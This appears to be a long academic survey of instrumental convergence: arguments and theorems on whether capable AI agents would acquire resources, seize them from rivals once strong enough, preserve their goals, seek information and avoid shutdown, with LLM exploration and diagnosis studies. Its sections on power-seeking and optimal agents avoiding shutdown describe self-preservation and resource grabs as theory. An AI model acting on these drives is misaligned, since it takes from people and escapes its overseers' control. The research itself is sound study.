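The results depend on several assumptions:

- Only the final state counts, so theft or a broken promise along the way has no cost in itself.
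- Extra resources never reduce the agent's options. They don't attract thieves, for instance, or take effort to look after.
- The agent can take the resources without losing as much as it gains.
- The agent always finds the best plan, however hard it is to find.
- The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so nothing in the basic model can damage it or switch it off.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems cannot search every plan and are part of the world they act on. They also say the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. I think the model is valuable because critics can see exactly which assumptions they need to reject.

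The theorems show that an agent will take something, but not how much. To show how much, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world in which each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

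The condition about the 0s matters. If the forest had 100 bits and the workshop had only two 0s left to fix, burning two bits of forest would be enough. The agent would have no reason to either burn or spare the other 98.

An agent that cares about a region doesn't necessarily protect the people living in it. In the toy world, the agent turns what it can into 1s and burns the rest, which would be bad for anyone there who preferred 0s.

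### How much an agent would take

A prover looking for a single proof gains less and less from each extra computer. Suppose that with r units of computing it succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−r). One unit gives it a 63% chance, two units 86% and three units 95%. If success is worth 1 and each unit costs c, its expected utility is:

1 − exp(−r) − cr

More computing raises the chance of success at the rate exp(−r), so the prover keeps buying it until that rate falls to c, at r = ln(1/c). If each unit costs 0.01, the prover stops near 4.6 units, with a 99% chance of success. If each unit costs 0.001, it stops near 6.9 units, so a tenfold drop in cost adds only 2.3 units. If computing costs nothing, the prover never stops, because one more unit always helps slightly.

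An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gains as much from the millionth unit of resource as from the first, if each unit makes a paperclip worth 1 and getting it uses up something worth 0.01. More generally, according to Arbital, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule.

An agent also has to divide what it has between acquiring knowledge and acquiring resources. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, it should do this so that the last unit put into each use adds the same amount to expected utility. A prover that would gain more from an hour of reading than from an hour of computing should read.

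Bostrom thinks that advanced technology could let an agent gather resources with almost no effort or material. The agent could launch one self-copying space probe, and the probe's descendants would gather resources from other stars without further input from the agent. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the surplus to build defences, or computers to work out better plans for the planet. He concludes that a superintelligence with no rivals and almost any final goal would keep expanding until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach.

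The prover would not keep acquiring resources forever just because each new unit required a smaller sacrifice. Each unit adds about 63% less than the one before, so the sacrifice would have to shrink at least that fast. A self-copying probe might achieve this, but only if the agent had no other reason to hold back. An agent that cared about leaving other planets untouched would give up something it valued with each planet it used, however little effort the probes took.

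### Bounded goals and good-enough plans

Designers could try to limit how many resources an agent acquires by limiting its goal. This may not be enough, because even Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to check its count. Arbital suggests combining a goal that limited effort can satisfy, within a limited region of space and time, with a penalty for affecting the rest of the world. An agent with both should take roughly the minimum it needs. Building one would take deliberate work, and if that work failed, the agent might acquire more.

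The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that agents could "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A prover that accepts a 95% chance of success can stop at three units of computing. An agent that maximises a bounded utility would still gain from raising that chance to 99%, but a satisficer has no need to act on the difference.

Another weakness of satisficing is that a plan using 300 units also passes the test, and the rule doesn't make the prover choose the plan that uses three. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a satisficer could reliably reach its threshold by building a second, powerful agent that does maximise. Designers could tell the satisficer to choose the acceptable plan that takes it the least effort and resources, but that plan might be very harmful to everyone else.

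### Trade, theft and rivals

Resources often belong to somebody, and an agent can buy them as well as steal them. The AI researchers Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall argued that trade and cooperation help with most goals too, so intelligent systems would tend to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while trade brings in more than force would.

Suppose an agent would gain 10 units of utility by trading with a neighbour. Attacking would gain it 15 if it succeeded and lose it 20 if it failed. While the agent is weak and has only a 60% chance of success, attacking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 20 = 1, so it trades. Once it is strong enough to have a 95% chance, attacking has an expected utility of 13.25, and an agent with no scruples attacks.

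The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that space holds so many resources that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent could take both the asteroids and the Earth. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores around 100 million more. To prove that the agent would leave these resources alone, Tipler would need to show that collecting them uses more resources than it gains.

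Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro's website, describes equally powerful rivals that make themselves as complicated as possible, so that competitors have to waste resources keeping track of them. All of them would lose resources this way, which would give them a reason to make peace. Weaker agents might also survive alongside stronger ones, because setting a hard problem seems to be much easier than solving it. This last argument relies on the unproved conjecture that P does not equal NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

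Rivals can also make an agent want more. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He thought that a man who would be content with moderate power still seeks more, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. Even kings, who have the most power, keep working to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

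Hobbes's mechanism depends on other people, unlike Omohundro's. A chess robot alone in the universe could still benefit from a faster computer, but it would have nobody to defend the computer from. Rivalry can also mean that no amount is ever enough. If two countries each feel safe only with 10% more soldiers than the other, an army of 100 leads to one of 110, then 121, then about 133, and the two never feel safe at the same time. Hobbes noted in the same chapter that the desire for comfort and the fear of death incline people to obey a common power, which could end such a race.

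### Whether useful means pursued

Philosophers used convergent reasons long before anyone applied them to AI, and often reached more optimistic conclusions. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives several examples. On one reading of Kant, people should want a world where they help one another, because everyone sometimes needs help, whatever their goals. John Rawls based his theory of justice partly on "primary goods", which people would want regardless of their idea of a good life.

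Sharadin accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, putting up an umbrella promotes staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so whether it succeeds depends on what "promotes" means. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal. He argues that neither kind supports the premise, and that accepting either would undermine the case for alarm.

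Whether taking 100 units of computing promotes the prover's goal depends on the alternative. It makes success far more likely than taking none. Compared with taking 4.6 units, it raises the chance of success by only one percentage point and, at 0.01 per unit, costs about 0.95 more.

Defenders of Bostrom can reply that an agent doesn't need a theory of promotion, because it can compare the expected utilities of its plans and choose the best, as the agent does in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proofs. This is a good reply, but defenders then have to show that the best plan for most goals involves extreme acquisition. Alex Turner and others have tried to settle that question with theorems about power-seeking.

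*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes a different item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A critic in an online discussion of the paper gives a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

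The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she chooses something that will prevent it. Rhys Southan answered a similar objection by saying that an agent can take its present goal into account and still regard the goal's failure as irrelevant to a future in which it no longer has that goal.

The critic's reply is convincing for an agent that maximises expected utility in the usual way, because such an agent judges the future by the goals it has when it chooses. Another participant considered an agent that judges each day by that day's goals. That agent would not protect its present goal, but would want to switch immediately to one that was very easy to achieve. Southan does not claim that AI systems will abandon their goals, and he accepts that they might keep them for reasons other than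 instrumental rationality.

Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, their argument does little to weaken the case for acquiring resources. A robot that wants to win tomorrow's chess match has a reason to get a faster computer today, as long as it expects to still want to win tomorrow.

The remaining dispute is over Omohundro's claim that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility because they could otherwise be exploited. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) and Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) both reject this inference. Thornley points out that an agent may have gaps in its preferences and still avoid being exploited.

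Suppose a prover has no preference between working on a geometry problem and working on a number theory problem. Adding a free hour of computing improves the geometry option, but the prover still doesn't prefer it to number theory. It might therefore swap geometry with the free hour for number theory, then swap number theory for geometry without the free hour, and end up worse off by its own standards. It can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then keeps the number theory problem and loses nothing, even though no single utility function captures its preferences.

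Omohundro's defenders can answer that such an agent still has reasons to acquire resources. The prover may be unable to rank the two problems, but it prefers solving either one to solving neither, and more computing time would help with both. Bostrom's version of the argument does not assume perfectly consistent preferences. Without that assumption, though, it is harder to defend the claim that an agent would keep acquiring resources for ever smaller gains, because an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no preference between a slightly better chance of success and leaving a forest standing.

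## When an agent gains from more knowledge

Bostrom's sea squirt example suggests that knowledge is worth having only while there are choices left to make. Decision theory defines the value of information as how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it decides. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that this value is never negative when the information is free. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to those based on less, and Good answered that more evidence leads to better decisions. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage with a proof as well, and extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a card in bad light.

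### Good's theorem

Suppose a prize with utility 100 is behind one of two doors, and an agent may open only one. The agent assigns probability 0.6 to door A and 0.4 to door B, so opening A has an expected utility of 60. Before choosing, the agent can run a free test that identifies the correct door 80% of the time, wherever the prize is.

The test will indicate A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it does, the chance that the prize is behind A rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. The test will indicate B with probability 0.44, and the chance that the prize is behind B is then 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. Either way, the agent does best to open the door the test indicates. The agent will then win 80% of the time, so its expected utility rises from 60 to 80, and the test is worth 20. A perfect test would be worth 40, which is the most that any free information about the prize could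 be worth to it.

The general proof compares an agent that acts now with one that first learns the result of an experiment. P(e) is the probability of a result e, and V(a, e) is the expected utility of an action a once the agent knows that result.

1. The expected utility of an action today is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is: Σ P(e) V(a, e).
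2. An agent that acts now has to pick a single action for all the results, so the best it can get is max Σ P(e) V(a, e).
3. An agent that waits can pick the best action for each result separately, so it expects Σ P(e) max V(a, e).
4. After each result, the best action is at least as good as the one the agent would have picked today. Every term in the waiting agent's sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term for the agent that acts now, and so is the total.

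The two totals are equal if the action that looks best today would still be among the best after every possible result. If some possible result would make a different action strictly better, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure of door A. If the same test indicates B, the chance that the prize is behind A falls only to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The agent opens A whatever the test shows, so its expected utility is 90 with or without the test. Such a test is worthless to any agent whose confidence in one door is at least as high as the test's accuracy.

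### What it means to know more

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell asked when one experiment is better than another for everybody. Suppose someone randomly switches the result of the 80% test to the other door one time in six. The scrambled result is right 70% of the time. Anyone with the 80% test could produce a 70% test this way, so nobody could do better with the 70% test, whatever they believed or wanted. Blackwell also proved the converse. If one experiment is at least as useful as another in every decision, then the second is equivalent to a scrambled copy of the first.

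Most pairs of experiments don't have this relationship. Imagine a one-sided test that always names A when the prize is behind A, but names B only half the time when the prize is behind B. Which test is more useful depends on what the agent believed beforehand:

| Initial probability of door A | Expected utility with no test | With the 80% test | With the one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
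| 0.6 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 95 |

Changing what the agent can win behind each door can also reverse the ranking. Agents with different goals may therefore all gain from learning more but still disagree about which facts are worth learning, which limits what instrumental convergence can predict about knowledge.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches Good's conclusion with a different argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he describes each plan as a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An agent that has learned something can still ignore it and act as it would have before. Every lottery that was available therefore remains available, and learning can only add new ones.

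With a prior of 0.6, the agent can win with probability 0.6 by opening A or 0.4 by opening B. With the 80% test, it can also win with probability 0.8 by opening the door the test indicates, or 0.2 by opening the other. An agent that wanted to avoid the prize would gain as much from the test as one that wanted it. With a prior of 0.9, the agent could already reach any probability of winning between 0.1 and 0.9, so the test adds nothing.

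Tarsney applies the same reasoning to an agent that improves its own thinking to get more out of the evidence it already has. He treats having a larger set of available lotteries as one kind of power, so he counts gathering information as a way to gain power. He accepts that information is almost never completely free, but thinks Good's theorem is still a useful approximation.

### How far this kind of curiosity reaches

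An agent that values knowledge only as a means has reason to learn something only if knowing it could change a decision. For example, an agent trying to prove one theorem has reason to search for lemmas but not to learn the population of Lima.

A test can be worth running even if its result alone wouldn't change an agent's decision. Suppose the agent that is 90% sure of door A can run the 80% test twice, with independent errors. One result pointing to B wouldn't change its choice, but two would, since the prize would then have a 64% chance of being behind B. The pair of tests is worth 2.8, although either test alone is worth nothing, so an agent that judged each test separately would turn both down. Much useful knowledge works like this, because a fact may matter only when combined with others that the agent doesn't have yet.

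An agent with open-ended goals doesn't know which decisions it will face, so it has a reason to learn widely if learning takes little effort. Almost any fact about chemistry, for example, might one day help a paperclip maker. But a fact that is unlikely to be useful has little expected value, and finding and storing it can easily take more effort than it is worth. Good's theorem therefore supports a broad interest in knowledge much better than a limitless one.

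### When an agent would do better not to know

Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that Good's conclusion is false as a general claim about information. The proof depends on several premises, and if any one of them fails, an agent can be better off without the information.

The most common exception arises when the information is not free. The agent with a prior of 0.6 should pay up to 20 for the 80% test and refuse it at 25. An agent may also have to spend time or electricity, or risk an experiment going wrong. Thinking uses resources too, so a prover may do better to start work than to calculate exactly which papers are worth reading. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the lore among followers of Bayesian decision theory that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden cost of learning.

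The economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971 how public information can leave everyone worse off. For example, one farmer's crop succeeds only in a wet year and another's only in a dry year. Wet and dry years are equally likely, a good harvest is worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what they receive. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each gets 50 for certain, which has a utility of about 7.1. If a perfect forecast becomes public before they agree, the farmer with the good year ahead has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an equal chance of ending up with 100 or nothing, which has an expected utility of 5.

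The premise that learning leaves the agent's options unchanged does not hold in this case. The forecast does harm because both farmers see it. If one farmer could read it in secret, that farmer would agree to share only before a bad year and have an expected utility of about 8.5. When other agents react to what an agent knows, it may therefore have a reason to hide its knowledge as well as to acquire it.

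Ordinary risk aversion, like that of the farmers, is compatible with maximising expected utility, so the theorem still applies. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different kind, in which agents give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Suppose an agent counts the worst possible outcome in full, then multiplies each improvement on it by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. It can take a guaranteed 75 or open a door that has a 50% chance of hiding 100 and otherwise hides nothing. The door scores 0.5² × 100 = 25, so the agent takes the 75.

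This agent would refuse a free test that is 90% accurate. After a favourable result, the door would score 0.9² × 100 = 81, so the agent would open it. But before the test, the plan to open the door only if the result is favourable gives a 45% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 75 and a 5% chance of nothing. That plan scores 0.95² × 75 + 0.45² × 25, or about 72.8, which is less than the certain 75. An agent that maximised expected utility would accept the test, because the same plan has an expected utility of 82.5.

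Buchak's example drops the premise that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent could safely run the test if it could commit to taking the 75 whatever the result, but it knows that it would open the door after a favourable one. Following the lore that Wheeler describes, one could call this a hidden cost of learning. But if every harm that follows from learning counts as a cost, the claim that free information never does harm becomes true by definition.

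Good also assumed that an agent assigns an exact probability to everything that matters. Some philosophers think that evidence is often too thin for that, and would let an agent hold a range of probabilities instead. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 40 or a bet on a fair coin that pays 100 if it wins. The agent also has very little idea whether a new drug works, so its probability that the drug works ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. It is cautious and judges each option by the lowest expected utility in the range. The bet has an expected utility of 50, so the agent takes the bet.

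A friend who knows both facts now offers to say whether "the coin landed heads if and only if the drug works" is true. If the friend answers yes, heads is as likely as the drug working, so the probability of heads widens to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the friend answers no, heads is as likely as the drug failing, which gives the same range. Either answer lowers the worst case for the bet to 10, so the agent takes the 40. It would have done better, by its own present standards, not to listen. Defenders of imprecise probabilities disagree about whether this is a fault in the beliefs or in the cautious rule for acting on them.

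The remaining premise is that the agent will use the information well. If an agent is 90% sure that door A is the winning door, but knows that it would always follow the result of an 80% accurate test, it should refuse the test, because taking it would lower its chance of winning from 90% to 80%. A person who avoids checking share prices for fear of selling in a panic reasons in the same way. Given new information, an agent may update its beliefs badly, choose badly or come to want something different. An agent that could correct the weakness would benefit from the information, so more intelligent agents may have fewer reasons of this kind to stay ignorant.

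### Exploring and exploiting

An agent often has to learn by acting, and every attempt to learn uses up a turn. The standard model of this is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent chooses among several arms, each of which pays out at a rate it doesn't know. Exploiting means pulling the arm that looks best so far, and exploring means trying another to learn about it.

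An agent that only exploits can get stuck with the worse option. Suppose one arm pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%. About 6% of the time, the better arm fails on its first pull and the worse one succeeds. An agent that always chooses the arm with the higher success rate so far will then never pull the better arm again, because that arm's rate stays at zero while the other's stays above zero.

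How much exploring is worthwhile depends on how long the agent has left. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a game in which a safe arm always pays 10. An unknown arm costs 8 to pull and pays 24, for a net gain of 16, but the players don't know this until one of them tries it. Suppose a player thinks the unknown arm has a 25% chance of paying 24 and a 75% chance of paying nothing.

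The first pull then has an expected return of 0.25 × 16 − 0.75 × 8 = −2, 12 less than the safe arm. The player also has a 25% chance of gaining an extra 6 in every later round, an average of 1.5 a round. With nine rounds in total, the expected gain over the eight later rounds is 12, which exactly offsets the expected loss on the first pull. With ten or more rounds the player should explore, and with 100 rounds exploring adds 136.5 to the expected total return.

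Patience has the same effect as a long game. A player that plays forever but values each round at 80% of the one before would gain 6 from exploring and lose 12. At 95%, it would gain 28.5. The statistician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that, for a single player who discounts the future at a constant rate, the best strategy is to score each arm using only its own record and pull the arm with the highest score. An arm with a short record can score higher than a familiar arm with the same average, because it may turn out to be much better.

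Agents with distant goals therefore have more reason to gather knowledge than agents with a task to finish today, and they should do most of it early. In the example, once nine rounds remain, a player that hasn't tried the unknown arm has nothing to gain by trying it. Knowledge is also easy to share. The unknown arm pays every player the same amount, so anyone who sees the result of one player's exploring learns as much as the explorer. Each player would gain from the knowledge but would prefer that someone else do the exploring.

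### Whether language models gather enough information

A language model that can explain the bandit problem may still explore poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had models choose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. In their harder version, one button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it was told to reason step by step and given a running summary of each button's results.

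Later experiments with other models found similar problems. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used two two-armed bandits, one in which both arms paid out 25% of the time and one in which the arms paid out 75% and 25% of the time. The models explored too little in both. They learned slowly from results and almost always chose the arm they favoured. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes output more random, had mostly superficial effects on their behaviour. Exploring could not have raised their expected winnings when both arms were equal, but the models had no way to know that in advance.

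In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searched for the best outcome with a limited number of tries. Simple programs that explored first and then used what they had found beat the models on every task, at every limit. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, models often found a small hill and spent most of their remaining tries near it. The detailed analysis of these failures concerns Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

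The wording of a task also matters, although the mathematics doesn't include it. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the arms labels that suggested how good they were. Models explored less when the labels seemed informative, which helped when the labels matched the real rewards but severely hurt performance when they didn't. Relying on labels is sensible if they are usually accurate, and it reduces the need to explore. A model that trusts a misleading label makes a mistake similar to that of the agent that starts out 90% sure of door A without good reason.

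An agent can explore too little, but it can also check its findings too little. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory campaign with noisy measurements, where a high reading could reflect a good candidate or chance. Five models had a fixed budget to divide between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three used most of it for retesting. On an artificial set of candidates, another relied too much on single readings, and all five made a worse final pick than a basic scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, and on real protein data it made two of them choose much better. Those two seem to have lacked ideas about what to try, rather than the willingness to try it.

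An agent can also gather information by asking questions. *QuestBench* (Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, 2025) tested this with problems that each lacked one necessary fact. The model had to pick from a list the question that would supply that fact. The leading models of the time did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often failed to find the right question even for problems they could solve when they had all the facts. A model can therefore be good at using information without being good at seeking it, at least among models of that generation.

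Training is a likely explanation. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how many of an environment's important places, objects and possible actions agents discovered. Agents trained with rewards for completing tasks behaved narrowly and repetitively, which hurt their later performance. The paper proposes mixing in training runs that reward exploration, and giving agents time to explore before they start a task. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also found that weak exploration limits agents' knowledge of their environment more than poor recall does. Developers usually reward agents for finishing in few steps, which gives them little reason to explore beyond what the current task requires.

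*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers improved exploration by training models for it and by having them carry out a classical exploration algorithm step by step. These experiments count against the idea that a strong drive for knowledge appears automatically in any system clever enough to hold a conversation. They don't count against Good's theorem, which is about what would help an agent, not what a given agent will do.

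### Choosing questions and tests in medicine

Diagnosis is a practical test of these skills, because each question or scan may change the treatment and most of them cost money. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system reads a few sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, this model invents a plausible one, so that missing results don't reveal which tests matter.

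The Microsoft team also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses the tests that would best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The panel keeps gathering information until it is confident enough to commit to a diagnosis.

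| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's model o3 gathered plenty of information on its own, but inefficiently. Nori and colleagues thought it "seemed to lack a theory of information value", because it ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering instead of those that would reduce its uncertainty most for the money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The plain model suspected the antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, and the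 patient admitted drinking it. The panel then confirmed this with a blood test, spending $795 in total.

Extra information still had some value after the cheap questions ran out. Moving from the budgeted version to the combined panels raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost $4,788 more per case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a correct diagnosis matters.

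Nori and colleagues also found that models which spent more on tests tended to be more accurate. They suggest that stronger reasoning models identify more possible diseases and so have more reasons to test. This is some evidence that more intelligent systems seek more information, as Bostrom would expect. But all the models had instructions to find a diagnosis, so the result concerns intelligent systems pursuing a goal they were given.

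*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians got 22% of the difficult cases right unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version of the system got 81% of the difficult cases right. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system chooses questions, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its plan as results arrive. The physicians in the comparison were individual generalists, who would normally send such patients to specialists.

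None of the journal's difficult cases involved a healthy patient, so the original benchmark did not test whether the system would leave someone alone when it should. A study by Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues suggests that AI systems often don't. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), they asked 24 AI systems to write plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. In the two-thirds of visits where the physician ordered no tests, every AI system recommended some, often a standard set.

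The systems recommended a standard set of tests for almost everyone, which looks more like a habit than a judgement about which results could change the treatment. They also paid nothing for the tests, and telling them to keep costs down only partly closed the gap with the physicians. The physicians may sometimes have tested too little, though, and the study didn't follow what happened to the patients.

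## Whether most possible goals favour keeping options and gaining power

Several researchers have tried to settle whether seeking power is the best plan for most goals by counting the possible goals on each side.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left road leads to one outcome and the right road leads to a choice of two. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each of the three outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right in 2/3 of cases. If the right road led to a choice of nine outcomes, the agent would go right in 90% of cases.

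The agent usually takes the right road because its favourite outcome is usually there, even if it doesn't like having options. But the calculation assumes that both roads are equally easy. Suppose the outcomes' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and taking the right road subtracts 0.2 from the value the agent gets. It then goes right in only 47% of cases if that road has two outcomes, and in 70% if it has nine.

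### How Turner and colleagues measure power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the counting idea into theorems about Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. The agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward one step later counts γ (gamma) times as much, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means a more patient agent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward in total. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

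Their main example amounts to an agent's irreversible choice between entering a left room, entering a right room and shutting down. Each room has an entrance and two places beyond it. In the right room, the agent can stay in either place for good. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after each visit, though it can keep returning.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as:

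POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. It then averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A place in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The place in the left room where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

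These numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. If every reward function in the average favoured being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. To avoid choosing a favoured set, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. A ghost is about to catch the player, who can die or escape to a cherry or an apple. If dying is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, there are six ways to assign these numbers to the three outcomes, and dying is best in two of them. Survival is best in the other four, which is 2/3 again, and any three different numbers would give the same count. In this literature, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with,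 at least as many reshufflings of them support the claim as oppose it.

### What the theorems prove

One of the main theorems applies when everything an agent could do from state B has a counterpart among the things it could do from state A, once we relabel the states. For most reward functions, A then has at least as much power as B, however patient the agent is. If the agent must choose between A and B, with no other way into either region, heading for A also tends to be optimal. The right room contains a copy of the left room in this sense and has an extra place to stay, so going right tends to be optimal.

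The other main theorem is about very patient agents, which care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent looks for the best state, or loop of states, in which to spend that future, so it tends to end up in whichever part of its surroundings has more states or loops where it could stay. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the example with the two rooms, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutting down is best for about 24% of these agents, the left room for 29% and the right room for 47%.

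The definition of power used here does not imply that agents always seek it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going north gives a choice of three final outcomes and going north-east gives a choice of only two of those three. The northern state has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But going north is a detour for any agent whose favourite outcome is one of the two available from the north-east, so going north-east is optimal in 2/3 of cases.

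Knowledge also affects how much power an agent has. A person could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say she has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their measure that counts only the policies an agent knows about. In their example there are five final outcomes, two of which require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With evenly spread rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2. Once it knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, its power is 3/4, and once it can reach all five, 5/6. So an agent can gain power by studying its surroundings, without acquiring anything else.

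The theorems give less support for a drive to acquire resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate them, to the detriment of other agents. Money and computers usually add to what an agent can do, but getting them takes time and rules out other plans, so the step from keeping options to acquiring resources needs a separate argument. The theorems also assume that the agent observes its surroundings completely and always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

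### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that for each setting that leads Pac-Man to die, there are n settings that lead him to survive, with none counted twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The procedure can be very crude. One of their examples takes a number from one to six as its setting and chooses death only if the number is one, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so this result doesn't apply to it.

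Being retargetable takes some ability. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN explored so poorly that it never learned to leave the first room, and no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. A later one, Go-Explore, could find its way around the level, so designers could send it to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, and therefore to produce agents that more often seek power. They thought the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect only because those agents couldn't learn such complicated plans.

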